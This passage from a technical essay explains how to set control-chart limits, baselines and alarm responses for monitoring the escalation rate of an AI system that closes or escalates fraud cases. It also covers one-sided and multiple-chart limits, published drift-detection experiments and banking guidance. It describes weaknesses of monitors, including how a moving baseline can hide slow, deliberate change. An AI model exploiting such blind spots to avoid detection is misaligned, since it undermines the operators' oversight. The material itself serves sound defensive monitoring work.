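Run lengths vary widely around their average. With three-sigma limits, half of all first false alarms come within 256 days and 22% come within 90 days, so an early false alarm does not mean that the limits are wrong. Detection delays vary just as much. If the rate fell to 7%, there would be a one-in-ten chance of the fall going undetected for about 89 days or more, by which time about 890 escalations would have been missed.

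An operator can instead limit the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), which describes software for comparing hospitals, sets out both options. The limit can be set so that a hospital performing as expected triggers one false signal every five years on average, or so that no more than a chosen share of such hospitals signal within five years. For a 10% chance of a false alarm in 90 days, the daily probability must be 1 − 0.9^(1/90) = 0.0012, which puts the example's limits at about 3.25 standard deviations.

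This approach slows detection when the baseline is short. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) widened the limits of a chart of process variance so that the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 observations was 25%, allowing for estimation error. With fewer than 50 baseline samples, the limits became so wide that a real change could go undetected for all 1,000 observations.

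The formula A = 1/p also assumes that days are independent. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, showed that if the chance of a false alarm on any given day is at most α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) + ½ under any form of dependence. For three-sigma limits this is 186 days instead of 370. The worst case would be a chart whose first false alarm always came within the first 370 days, with each day equally likely. If the chance stays at or below α whatever happened on earlier days, the average run length is at least 1/α, and the average time to the k-th false alarm is at least k/α. An operator who can tolerate three false alarms before reviewing the chart could therefore expect three-sigma limits to last at least 1,100 days. Neither guarantee applies if overdispersion has made the limits too narrow, because the daily chance of a false alarm then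 exceeds α.

### Putting a price on each error

Three-sigma limits are a convention. According to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, an appendix to an online guide to control charts, Shewhart thought the right limits depended largely on the cost of looking for special causes that do not exist, and judged three standard deviations a reasonable balance. SQC Online's *About Control Charts* notes that the British Standard uses 3.09, which gives a false alarm every 500 points. Neither limit reflects what a missed fraud costs a particular bank.

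*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes guidelines that tell organisations to aim for the shortest possible mean time to detection and to define how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate. The first instruction makes sense only together with the second, since the quickest chart of all is one that raises an alarm every day. A simple yearly cost brings the two together:

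cost = (365/A₀) × F + r × A₁ × H.

A₀ is the average number of days between false alarms, and F is the cost of investigating one. A₁ is the average delay in days, H is the harm per day from an undetected change, and r is the expected number of changes per year. The formula omits the cost of investigating real alarms because it is about the same for every chart. SAS, another maker of statistical software, calls this the economic design approach, as opposed to fixing the run lengths or the error probabilities directly.

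Suppose each false alarm takes 16 hours of staff time at $50 an hour, so F is $800. Suppose also that one in ten of the lost escalations is a fraud with an average loss of $1,000. A fall to 7% then costs $1,000 a day. If one such fall happens each year, three-sigma limits cost about $40,000 a year, nearly all of it from delay. Two-sigma limits cost $18,600, of which $13,300 is staff time, and the pair of cumulative sums costs $8,500.

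The ranking depends only on the ratio of F to H. With one fall a year, two-sigma limits lead to a smaller total loss than three-sigma limits whenever a false alarm causes less loss than about two days of harm. They lead to a smaller total loss than the cumulative sums only if a false alarm causes less loss than about a seventh of a day of harm.

The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, which probably makes the tighter limits look better than they are. With one real change a year, two-sigma limits raise about 17 false alarms for each real one. Staff who have found nothing 17 times are likely to look less carefully the next time, so a real change may go unnoticed for longer even after it triggers an alarm.

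### Why a fall may need a tighter limit

A fall in the escalation rate does more harm than a rise. If the example system starts to escalate 9% of cases, reviewers receive ten extra cases a day. At 12 minutes each, these take two hours and cost $100 a day, and the reviewers may notice the longer queue before the chart raises an alarm. If the rate falls to 7%, the harm is ten times as large and nobody sees the missing cases.

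Symmetrical limits detect a rise sooner than a fall of the same size, because the spread of a low rate grows as the rate rises and shrinks as it falls. With three-sigma limits, a rise from 8% to 9% takes about 24 days to detect, compared with 39 for a fall to 7%.

The operator can choose each limit separately by trying different values in the cost formula. With one fall and one rise a year, the total cost in the example is lowest when the lower limit is about 2.15 standard deviations below the centre and the upper limit is about 2.75 above it. The lower limit would raise a false alarm every 63 days and detect a fall to 7% in about a week. Rough cost estimates are enough, because any lower limit between 2.0 and 2.3 keeps the cost within about 5% of the minimum, and doubling the assumed harm moves the best limit only to about 2.0.

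An operator who cares only about falls can drop the upper limit and use the whole false-alarm allowance on the lower one. *On the Performance of Different Control Charting Rules* (Riaz, Mehmood and Does, 2011) describes this for one-sided charts. A probability of 0.27% on one side corresponds to a limit at 2.78 standard deviations. For a fall to 7%, this shortens the average delay from 39 days to 23, with no increase in false alarms. However, a rise can also indicate a fault, such as a failing log source, so most operators should keep some upper limit.

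A change is most likely just after an update to the model or its instructions. A cumulative sum can allow for this with a head start, which means starting at half its threshold instead of zero. In the figures from *Time Weighted Control Charts*, a head start cuts the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 points to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm drops only from 465 points to 430. If the update has changed nothing, the sum usually falls back towards zero within days.

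### Volume and grouping period

Higher volume makes the same change easier to detect because the limits narrow with the square root of the number of cases. With three-sigma limits, the average delay in detecting a fall from 8% to 7% is 97 days at 500 cases a day, 13 days at 2,000 and three days at 5,000. Fewer escalations are also lost before the alarm, about 480 at the lowest volume and 150 at the highest, even though the larger system loses ten times as many each day.

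These figures assume binomial variation. If the data are overdispersed, extra volume eventually stops helping. A very large operator's charts may also detect changes too small to matter. The operator can then widen the limits by the largest change it will accept, so that a shift from 8.0% to 7.9% does not cause an investigation.

Grouping days into weeks has some of the same effect as higher volume. A weekly point in the example covers 7,000 cases, so three-sigma limits are about one percentage point from the centre. They detect a fall to 7% in 1.9 weeks on average, or 13 days, if the fall begins at the start of a week. False alarms come once every 370 weeks, or about seven years. An operator willing to accept one false alarm a year could tighten the limits to 2.35 standard deviations and cut the delay to about nine days, close to that of the daily cumulative sum.

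Weekly points are worse for large changes. If the rate falls to 6%, a weekly chart can't raise an alarm until the week ends, even if it is certain to detect the fall, and by then the operator may have lost 140 escalations. With the daily three-sigma chart, the operator would lose about 90 on average, and with the cumulative sum about 60. A daily chart would also detect a complete stop in escalations the next day.

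The average run length is measured in points, so plotting points more often produces more false alarms in a given time. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that plots 30 temperature readings an hour. At that rate, an average run length of 370 points means one false alarm every 12.3 hours of production on average. The factory found that standard charts would stop the line far too often. An operator who switches from daily to hourly points would need limits of about 3.9 standard deviations to keep to one false alarm a year.

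### What extra run rules do

Many charting programs offer additional rules that look for patterns inside the limits. The best known come from a 1956 handbook by Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the American telephone system. In addition to a single point beyond three sigma, they raise an alarm for:

- two out of three successive points beyond two sigma on the same side;
- four out of five beyond one sigma on the same side;
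- eight in a row on the same side of the centre line.

All four rules together raise a false alarm about every 92 points, or four times a year on a daily chart, compared with every 370 points for the three-sigma limits alone. The last rule, which signals after eight points in a row on one side of the centre line, raises more false alarms by itself than the three-sigma limits do. If each point is equally likely to fall above or below the line, the average wait for such a run is 2⁸ − 1 = 255 points. This rule and the three-sigma limits together raise a false alarm about every 150 points.

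In return, the operator learns of small changes sooner. After a fall to 7%, about 89% of days are below the old centre line. A chart with both the three-sigma and eight-in-a-row rules would then take about 12 days to raise an alarm instead of 39. But the cumulative sum takes eight days and raises less than half as many false alarms, so an operator who already uses it gains little from the extra rules.

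Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen (2018), in *Sense and sensibility*, measured how strongly an alarm indicates a real shift. They simulated 60,000 series of 10, 20 or 40 points, half of them with a shift of two standard deviations, and calculated the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely an alarm is in a series with a shift as in one without. The ratio was 28 for the three-sigma rule on ten points. It fell as they added rules or lengthened the series, because both created more opportunities for false alarms.

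The same authors favour two rules that adapt to the length of the series. One signals when a run on one side of the centre line is unusually long, with a limit of about log₂(n) + 3 for n points. The other signals when the series crosses the centre line too few times. *Two Types of Errors* reports a simulation of 2,000 series of 24 points. The two rules signalled in 885 of the 1,000 series with a shift and 73 of the 1,000 without, a likelihood ratio of 12. If one series in 20 contains a real shift, the odds that such an alarm is true are 12 to 19, so it is still more likely to be false. The shifts in both simulations were large and sudden, but Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen say their own hospital data more often show trends, waves and single outliers.

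An operator can keep the overall false-alarm rate constant by moving the lines for each rule outwards. Riaz and colleagues give a formula for a rule that requires at least j of the last k points beyond a line:

α = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(k−i), for i from j to k.

Here p is the chance that one point crosses the line, C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i points from k, and α is the chance that the whole group of k points triggers the rule. If the rule triggers when at least two out of three points cross the line on one side, and α = 0.0027, the line has to be 1.88 standard deviations from the centre. Rules using more points generally had a better chance of detecting a shift. This comparison assumed that all k points came after the shift, so it leaves out the time needed to collect them.

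A rule programmed to signal when exactly two of three points are beyond a line, rather than at least two, would fail to respond to the worst changes. Riaz and colleagues tested such a rule on a chart of variance. It signalled 44% of the time when the variance doubled, but only 0.4% of the time when the variance rose tenfold, because all three points were then usually beyond the line. Software such as shewhartr's *ARL by Monte Carlo simulation* lets the operator calculate the average run length for a chosen set of rules before using them.

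### Many charts at once

False alarms increase with the number of charts. Suppose the operator of the example system tracks five measures: the escalation rate, the undecided rate, the share of shallow closures, the depth of closed cases, and the depth of escalated cases. If each measure has one daily chart for all cases and one for each of 11 groups, there are 60 charts. With three-sigma limits, they produce an average of 60 × 0.0027 = 0.16 false alarms a day, or one about every six days. If the charts are independent, at least one gives a false alarm on 15% of days.

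The charts share cases, so they are not independent. This doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them cluster. A single unusual batch of payments might set off the overall chart and three group charts on the same day. Because those four alarms come from one event, they are weaker evidence of drift than four independent alarms would be.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm probability by the number of charts. For one false alarm a year across all 60 charts, each needs limits of about 4.1 standard deviations. On the overall escalation chart, these limits raise the average delay in detecting a fall to 7% from 39 days to nearly three years, and a fall to 6% from 4.5 days to 44 days. At an 8% escalation rate, any group with fewer than about 190 cases a day would have no lower limit. In a fraud-model simulation discussed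 later, raising the limit from three to four standard deviations only about doubled the delay, so the added delay depends heavily on the size of the change.

The correction slows cumulative sums much less, because the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows linearly. To limit 60 pairs of sums to one false alarm a year in total, the threshold for detecting a fall in the overall rate to 7% has to rise from 35 to about 65, which increases the average delay from eight days to 14.

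Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Nguyen and Wang point to earlier work that applies this to many processes at once. In the usual procedure, the operator calculates each chart's p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The operator then finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is no more than i × q/60, where q is the chosen rate, and raises an alarm on that chart and every chart ranked before it. With q = 0.0027, a single changed chart must pass the same strict test as under Bonferroni. But if a new model version moves 20 charts at once, each needs only a p-value below 0.0009, equivalent to limits of 3.3 standard deviations. The method therefore suits changes that affect the whole system and helps little when only one customer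 group changes.

The operator could also allow only the five overall charts to raise alarms and use the other 55 to find the source. False alarms would then occur about once every 74 days with three-sigma limits. Since overall figures can hide a change in one group, an important group such as the complex cases should keep its own alarm.

A tiered response keeps all 60 charts but varies the effort spent on each alarm. A first crossing on a group chart might prompt a 15-minute look at the logs, with a full investigation only if the chart crossed the same limit again within a week. The 60 charts raise about 59 false alarms a year, so the quick looks would take 15 hours, compared with more than 900 for full investigations. Chance alone would trigger a full investigation only about once in 21 months across all 60 charts. The rule would be very slow to detect small changes, which rarely cross a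 three-sigma limit twice in a week, so it should apply only where a cumulative sum also monitors the overall rate. The guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* similarly combine automated detection with structured human review for the most serious alarms.

For the example system, it would be reasonable to run cumulative sums on the five overall measures and on complex cases, with thresholds set so that staff can handle the combined rate of false alarms. The remaining group charts would get the quick look.

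### Experiments that vary the threshold

Several experiments published in 2026 tested these trade-offs on AI systems, mostly in simulation. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared five methods that machine learning teams use to detect changes in incoming data. It simulated 30 days of monitoring with census records, in daily batches of 50 to 500, and ran each setting five times.

The population stability index, which compares two histograms and is popular in credit scoring, did worst when the data did not change. At the customary threshold of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12.2 days with batches of 150, on 1.6 days with batches of 200, and on none with batches of 300 or more. This happens because the threshold is fixed while chance variation depends on batch size. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an index of roughly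 9/n for a batch of n records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. A control limit calculated from each day's number of records avoids this problem.

Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results do not support this. Each of the three methods that used the correction had the same false-alarm count with and without it. The counts are also suspiciously low. A test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even on a single feature, yet the supposedly uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, averaged no more than 0.4. The correction may have been active in both versions.

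*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a cumulative sum chart at three thresholds. Simulated clinical models predicted 16 diseases in three artificial patient populations, which gave 48 runs. The chart tracked the gap in error rates between patients with public or no insurance and those with commercial insurance. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients. The first eight windows formed the baseline, and the thresholds were four, six and eight times the baseline standard deviation. From window 20, the researchers made the model miss more of the sick patients in the disadvantaged group.

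| Threshold | Changes detected, of 48 | Mean delay when detected (windows) | False alarms | Windows per false alarm | Mean delay if each missed change counts as 20 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.46 | 59 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.50 | 27 | 21 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.87 | 11 | 52 | 6.4 |

Doubling the threshold cut false alarms by more than four fifths, with only three fewer detections. However, the results differed greatly between populations. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one population and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. This second population had the noisiest baseline and therefore the highest thresholds. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population does not transfer to another. They advise setting a target false-alarm rate in advance and calibrating the threshold on data from the population where the model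 will run.

Part of the difference may come from the short baselines. A standard deviation estimated from eight windows is typically wrong by about 27%, and the threshold is wrong by the same proportion. The run lengths are also rough estimates, because the 48 runs contained only 576 monitored windows without a change. The numbers do not apply to an escalation rate, because the data are synthetic and the measure requires true outcomes, but the problem of transfer probably affects escalation rates too.

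A threshold that keeps adjusting to new data can miss failures. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors that predict when a robot will fail at a task. In one set of simulated tasks, a monitor that updated its threshold after every attempt raised false alarms on only 0.5% of successful attempts but flagged only 29% of failures. A version that updated only after successful attempts raised false alarms on 8.2% of them and flagged 94% of failures. The first version presumably raised its threshold because it counted failures as normal behaviour.

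### Delays that leave out missed changes

The delays that Roy and colleagues report include only the runs in which the chart detected the change. A stricter threshold misses more of the difficult changes, so the average leaves them out when they would have raised it. The last column of the table partly corrects for this by assigning each missed change a delay of 20 windows, the number remaining in its run and the least that detection could have taken. The mean delay at the strictest threshold then rises from 2.9 windows to at least 6.4. Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest adds 2.3 windows or more, instead of 1.4.

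In some experiments, leaving out missed failures reverses the result. *CURA* (2026) uses a cumulative sum to predict when an AI agent that operates a computer will fail. It reports lead time, the number of steps between the alarm and the end of the failed run, so a larger figure is better. The median lead time was 42 steps at the strictest of three thresholds, 31 at the middle one and 19 at the loosest. The strictest threshold looks best by this measure, but it caught only 28% of failures, compared with 42% at the middle threshold and 61% at the loosest. If a missed failure counts as zero lead time, the median across all failures is above zero only at the loosest threshold.

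The average delays in Singh's results can be similarly misleading. For the smallest change, one method raised an alarm on only 8% of the days after the change began, against 30% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, yet its average delay was shorter, at 7.0 days against 7.4. That average probably leaves out repetitions in which the method detected nothing. Another method never detected a change of any size, and Singh lists its delay as "N/A".

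A better measure is the share of changes that the chart detects within a fixed time, because missed changes stay in the denominator. With a deadline of 14 days, three-sigma limits would detect a fall to 7% in the example system 30% of the time, and two-sigma limits would detect it 95% of the time.

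## Responding to an alarm and resetting the baseline

After an alarm, the operator has to find out what changed while limiting any harm, because the system may still be closing cases that used to reach a person. Most causes fall under five questions, best asked in this order:

1. Is the data complete?
2. Did a definition change?
3. Did the case mix change?
4. Did the model, instructions, tools or policy change?
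5. Did a backlog among human reviewers feed back into the system?

The questions about data and definitions come first because they take minutes to answer, and a fault there would make the later checks misleading.

### Data and definitions

Suppose the example system logs closures and escalations separately, and one day the escalation log loses half of its records. The chart receives 40 escalations out of 960 cases, a rate of 4.2%, which is below the lower limit of 5.4% even though reviewers received their usual 80 cases. An independent count, such as the number of cases the upstream detector sent, would show that 40 are missing. The operator should compare the counts by hour and by case type, since duplicates in one place can hide losses in another.

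Definitions can change by accident. For example, a software release might give timeouts a new code, so that the chart's query stops counting them as escalations. To check, the operator can run one query on the raw logs from both the baseline period and the past week. If the two rates agree, a change in counting caused the alarm, and the operator should recalculate the baseline under the new definition.

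### Separating case mix from behaviour

Suppose half of the example's cases are card payments and half are bank transfers, and the system escalates 4% of card payments and 12% of transfers. Out of 1,000 cases, it escalates 20 + 60 = 80, or 8%. If card payments come to outnumber transfers by three to one, it escalates 750 × 0.04 = 30 card payments and 250 × 0.12 = 30 transfers, so the rate falls to 6% even though the system's behaviour has not changed.

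Often both change together. With w for each type's share of cases, e for its escalation rate, and primes for the values after the change, the difference in the overall rate is

E′ − E = Σ(w′ − w)e + Σw′(e′ − e).

The first sum is the effect of case mix and the second is the effect of behaviour. Suppose the mix moves to three to one and the system also starts to escalate only 8% of transfers. It now escalates 30 + 20 = 50 cases, 30 fewer than before. Case mix accounts for 20 of that drop and behaviour for 10.

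The split depends on which case mix the operator uses to measure the change in behaviour. On the old mix, the same change would have removed 20 escalations, and case mix would account for the other 10. The formula above suits an alarm better because it compares the system with what the baseline version would have done on the cases that arrived. Here the system made 50 escalations and the baseline version would have made 60. A difference of ten in one day is 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. Over a week, the counts are 350 and 420, a difference of 3.6 standard errors.

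The mix of cases can also change within a type. If small transfers become more common and the system has always escalated a smaller share of them, the escalation rate for all transfers will fall without any behavioural drift. Before concluding that the system has drifted, the operator should split the type further or use the baseline regression, which accounts for the transfer amount.

Even when a change in the mix of cases explains the alarm, the cause may be a fault upstream. Suppose an upstream rule breaks and two thirds of transfers never reach the system. It then receives 500 card payments and 167 transfers, again three to one, and escalates 20 of each. The rate is 6%, as before, but 333 transfers a day now go uninvestigated. The shares are the same in both situations, so the operator has to check the number of arrivals of each type.

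### Changes to the system and its surroundings

If the rates within each type have shifted, the operator should look for a change to the system around the time the shift began, which a cumulative sum can estimate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes recording when each configuration was in force and who owned it, which makes this search much quicker. Some changes come from outside the technical team, such as a new policy on which customers need review. Feng and colleagues suggest that hospital monitoring teams subscribe to internal mailing lists to hear about policy changes in advance.

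A matching date suggests a possible cause but doesn't confirm it, because dates can match by chance. If a team edits the system's instructions once a week on average, at random times, there is a 63% chance that at least one edit falls within three and a half days of any given date.

The provider of a hosted model may also change it without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites routing errors at Anthropic that affected up to 16% of requests to one of its Claude models in 2025, and a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that would run directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The operator's own change log would not have recorded the cause in either case.

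Reviewers can change the system's behaviour too. At 12 minutes each, the example's 80 daily escalations take 16 hours, a full day's work for two people. If one of them is away for five days, about 200 cases pile up. If the system has instructions to escalate only urgent cases when the queue is long, its escalation rate then falls. The remaining reviewer may also start to dismiss doubtful cases after a glance. If the system keeps past verdicts in its memory, it may learn from these dismissals to close similar cases, and the rate could stay low after the queue has cleared.

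Feng and colleagues describe a comparable loop in predictive policing, where a program retrained on observed crime kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. To check for such a loop, the operator can plot queue length and time per review alongside the escalation rate and see which changed first.

If none of the five checks finds a cause, the team can draw a cause-and-effect diagram, a tool Feng and colleagues borrow from hospital quality improvement. The effect goes at one end, and possible causes branch off by category. Their example effect is a fall in the accuracy of a system that predicts low blood pressure. For a fall in escalations, the branches might be the detector, the cases, the model, the tools and the reviewers.

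The operator can also restart the cumulative sum from zero. If the escalation rate has fallen to 7%, the sum tuned to that change should cross its threshold again in about eight days, whereas an unchanged system has about a 4% chance of crossing within a month. A second alarm within a few weeks is therefore strong evidence of a real change.

### Re-running past cases

Rerunning the system on a fixed set of past cases is the most direct way to tell whether the system or the cases have changed. The operator stores a random sample of cases from the baseline period, with the evidence available at the time, and later runs both the baseline and current versions of the system on it.

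Suppose the set has 1,000 cases, of which the baseline version escalates 80 and the current version 60. The current version closes 30 cases that the baseline escalated and escalates 10 that the baseline closed. If the two versions were equally likely to escalate, these 40 disagreements would split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √40 = 6.3. The difference of 20 is therefore 3.2 standard errors. The same two rates from separate samples of 1,000 cases would differ by only 1.8 standard errors. If both versions escalate about 80 cases while the live rate remains low, the cause is probably in the cases or in the system's surroundings.

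Language models can give different answers to the same input, so rerunning cases selected by their earlier outcome can show a change when the system hasn't changed. Suppose the system always escalates 60 of the 1,000 cases and escalates another 40 about half the time. A typical run gives 60 + 20 = 80 escalations. If the operator keeps only those 80 and runs the unchanged system on them again, it escalates about 60 + 10 = 70. The apparent fall of an eighth comes entirely from how the cases were selected. Using a random sample or running both versions afresh avoids this error.

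An operator can also re-run a smaller set of cases every day and chart the number escalated. Of 200 such cases, the same system would always escalate 12 and would escalate another 8 about half the time, for an average of 16. Because the cases never change, case mix doesn't affect the chart, and the daily count has a standard deviation of only 1.4, compared with 3.8 for 200 new cases. A fall from 16 to 11 would exceed three standard deviations and raise an alarm.

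Re-running cases has several blind spots:

- The set contains no examples of a new kind of fraud, so it cannot show how the system handles one.
- Stored evidence hides faults in live tools. If a log source has stopped responding, the system will still perform normally on the archive.
- A test without the live queue and memory will not reproduce a reviewer backlog.
- A difference between versions does not show which one is right. People have to read the cases on which they disagree.

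An alarm can leave the cause of a change uncertain. Chishti and colleagues note that a difference in a hosted model could come from new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the serving system or randomness, and that providers seldom disclose enough to tell. They ran fixed tests on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts with three to five runs of each. One model wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which they took as a sign of a silent update. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so a single failure is weak evidence. The test set was small, and they call the study exploratory.

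### What can follow, and who can order it

The cause determines both the response and what happens to the baseline.

| Finding | Response | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or duplicated records | Repair the data and replot the points | Keep |
| Changed definition | Apply one definition to old and new data | Recalculate from the same period |
| Changed case mix | Check the upstream detector and adjust staffing | Keep, and adjust for case mix |
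| Unplanned change in the system | Restore the earlier version and recheck recent closures | Keep |
| Change in the system that reviewers judge acceptable | Approve it in the same way as an upgrade | Open a new chart |
| Reviewer backlog | Add reviewers and stop the queue from influencing decisions | Keep |
| No cause found | Restart the cumulative sum and keep watching | Keep |

The operator should start limiting the harm before the investigation reaches a finding. The mildest step is more human review. Checking all 920 daily closures would take 184 hours, so reviewers have to concentrate on the riskiest ones. In the earlier version of the example with 100 complex cases a day, the system closes 65 of them, and reviewing those would take 13 hours. Even that much review could create the kind of backlog that distorts the system's behaviour, so it needs extra staff or a time limit.

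A stronger response is to narrow the system's authority. *Agent Reliability Profiles* defines five tiers of autonomy. At one tier, an agent handles a whole task and asks for help when uncertain. At the tier below, a person approves every material action. An operator could move the system down a tier for bank transfers only, so that it can recommend closing a transfer but cannot close it, and leave its authority over card payments unchanged.

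The operator can also return to an earlier version if one still exists. A hosted model may not have one, which leaves narrower authority as the main option. Restoring the old version does not correct cases already closed. In the twelve days of invented data, the change began on day 5 and the alarm came on day 11, by which time the system had closed about 6,500 cases. The restored version can recheck these cases and would be expected to flag roughly 80 for human review.

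Someone needs the power to order these steps without the developers' agreement. Feng and colleagues propose hospital units that would span clinical departments and could revise or suspend a model. They expect vendors to help design the monitoring but want an independent body to carry it out, because vendors have a conflict of interest in monitoring their own products. They also warn that an update meant to repair a model can make it worse, which is a reason to prefer a known earlier version to a hurried correction.

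It would be sensible to make protective steps easy to order and hard to undo. An alarm would be enough for the person on duty to order more review, narrower authority or a return to the earlier version. Restoring the authority, or accepting the new behaviour as a baseline, would need approval from someone independent of the development team. False alarms would add some review time, but nobody could end an investigation simply by declaring the new rate normal.

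### What US banking guidance covers

Banks have long had guidance on who should challenge a model and what to do when it deteriorates. The current US version is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued on 17 April 2026. It describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to bring about change. A model that no longer performs as expected may need to have its output adjusted or be redeveloped.

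A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. In a process for detecting money laundering, the guidance would therefore cover a statistical risk score, but not the fixed rule that flags a payment or the AI agent that investigates it.

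The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, so the exclusion matters less than it may seem. The Federal Reserve states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance, although supervisors can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. It expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the excluded AI tools remain subject to general risk management expectations, and that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use them. *Agent Reliability Profiles* argues that the exclusion has worsened a problem for regulators, who lack a shared vocabulary for agents and have limited means to compare them across banks.

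In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The title comes from the US government's new term for AI. The framework suggests that controls could be stronger where failure would have worse consequences, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, a system that closes cases by itself would need stronger controls than one that only recommends an outcome.

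*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, emphasises that the framework sets no new requirements for banks. The framework does describe much of what an alarm procedure needs. Banks may match monitoring thresholds to the consequences and expected variability of each use. For riskier uses, they may document and test how they would detect a failure, suspend the system and recover. The people who watch an agent should have the "authority and practical ability to intervene". Neither document gives a method for setting limits or baselines, so banks have to choose their own.

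### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline keeps the same centre line and limits until someone replaces them. A moving baseline recalculates both from recent data, such as the last 30 days. AWS's guidance for AI agents recommends a moving baseline, which saves work and adapts to gradual change.

Helm and colleagues simulated five interacting agents, each with a language model and a memory, that asked one another questions from a list of 50. The answers to ten of the questions changed over time. On these ten, agents that could replace old answers in memory remained much more accurate than agents that kept their first answer, whose accuracy fell to about 20%, no better than chance. The change in the group's behaviour as agents updated their answers was therefore useful learning.

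The chart tracked a single number summarising how the group's answers differed from one time to another. It repeatedly raised false alarms as the agents continued to learn when its limits were calculated from steps 100 to 300 and then kept fixed. Recalculating the limits from the previous 200 steps kept nearly all points within them.

A moving baseline adapts to harmful changes in the same way, and Helm and colleagues prove that a lasting shift eventually becomes invisible. Let S be the latest value, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the previous w values. The chart raises an alarm when S is more than k standard deviations from the mean, that is, when

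|S − m|/s > k.

Suppose every value is higher by d from some day on. While the window still contains older values, m rises by less than d, so the shift is partly visible. After w days, every value in the window is higher by d, so m has risen by exactly d and s is the same as it would have been without the shift. The two d's cancel in S − m, and from then on the chance of an alarm is the false-alarm rate. The formal proof assumes independent values from a stable distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold in practice or in their own simulation, but the cancellation does not depend on independence.

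Suppose the escalation rate in the example system falls from 8% to 7% and the chart uses three-sigma limits from a 30-day moving window. The daily chance of an alarm is about 2.6% on the first day, the same as with a fixed baseline, but drops to about 1% after ten days and returns to the false-alarm rate after 30. The chart has only about a one-in-four chance of ever detecting the fall. A chart with a fixed baseline has a 54% chance of detecting it within the same 30 days, and that chance keeps growing for as long as the rate stays at 7%.

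A cumulative sum with a moving baseline has the same weakness, because it accumulates evidence only while the shift is entering the window. In the example, the sum would tend to rise for about 15 days and gain about 38 on average, barely above its threshold of 35, so it would miss some falls of this size. A moving baseline can also hide slow, deliberate change.

A fixed baseline is better for most systems that close and escalate cases, because their versions change at known times and an operator can reset the chart then. If a system learns continuously and nobody can freeze its memory, the operator can use a moving baseline to catch sudden faults and a fixed one to show how far the system's behaviour has drifted.

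### Planned upgrades

A fixed baseline has to change when the operator deliberately changes the system. *Agent Reliability Profiles* distinguishes changes that void earlier evidence about an agent, changes that require a partial retest, and changes that have no effect. A new model would normally need a new chart, while for a small edit to the instructions it may be enough to re-run the fixed set of past cases. For a larger upgrade, the operator can proceed as follows:

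1. Set the conditions for acceptance in advance, separately for each important type of case.
2. Run the old and new versions side by side on the same live cases, with only the old version's decisions taking effect.
3. Have people review the cases on which the versions disagree, without knowing which version made which decision.
4. Have someone independent of the development team approve the upgrade and record the expected escalation rate and depth.
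5. Open a new chart for the new version, with limits based on its own decisions.
6. Continue a long-run chart that compares every version with the original baseline.

The first step follows the "compatibility gates" that Chishti and colleagues propose, which hold back an update if any category of test misses its threshold. Each category has its own threshold because a good overall score can hide a serious failure in one category. They set their thresholds by intuition and leave open how to calibrate them for systems whose answers vary between runs.

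Side-by-side running makes the comparison more precise because both versions decide the same cases. In the example, each version decides 14,000 cases over 14 days. Suppose they disagree on 280 of these, with the new version closing 180 that the old one escalates and escalating 100 that the old one closes. The new escalation rate is lower by 80/14,000, or 0.57 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12 points. Running the versions one after the other for 14 days each would have given a standard error of 0.32 points, even with an identical case mix. Reviewing the 180 cases that the new version would no longer escalate takes 36 hours and shows whether they needed to reach a person.

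The trial also supplies the first baseline data for the new version before it goes live. Two weeks of data are not enough to set reliable limits, so the operator should widen the limits to allow for estimation error and recalculate them as data accumulate. The trial does not fully match live operation, because the new version has not yet received reviewers' verdicts on its own escalations and running two systems may slow the tools they share.

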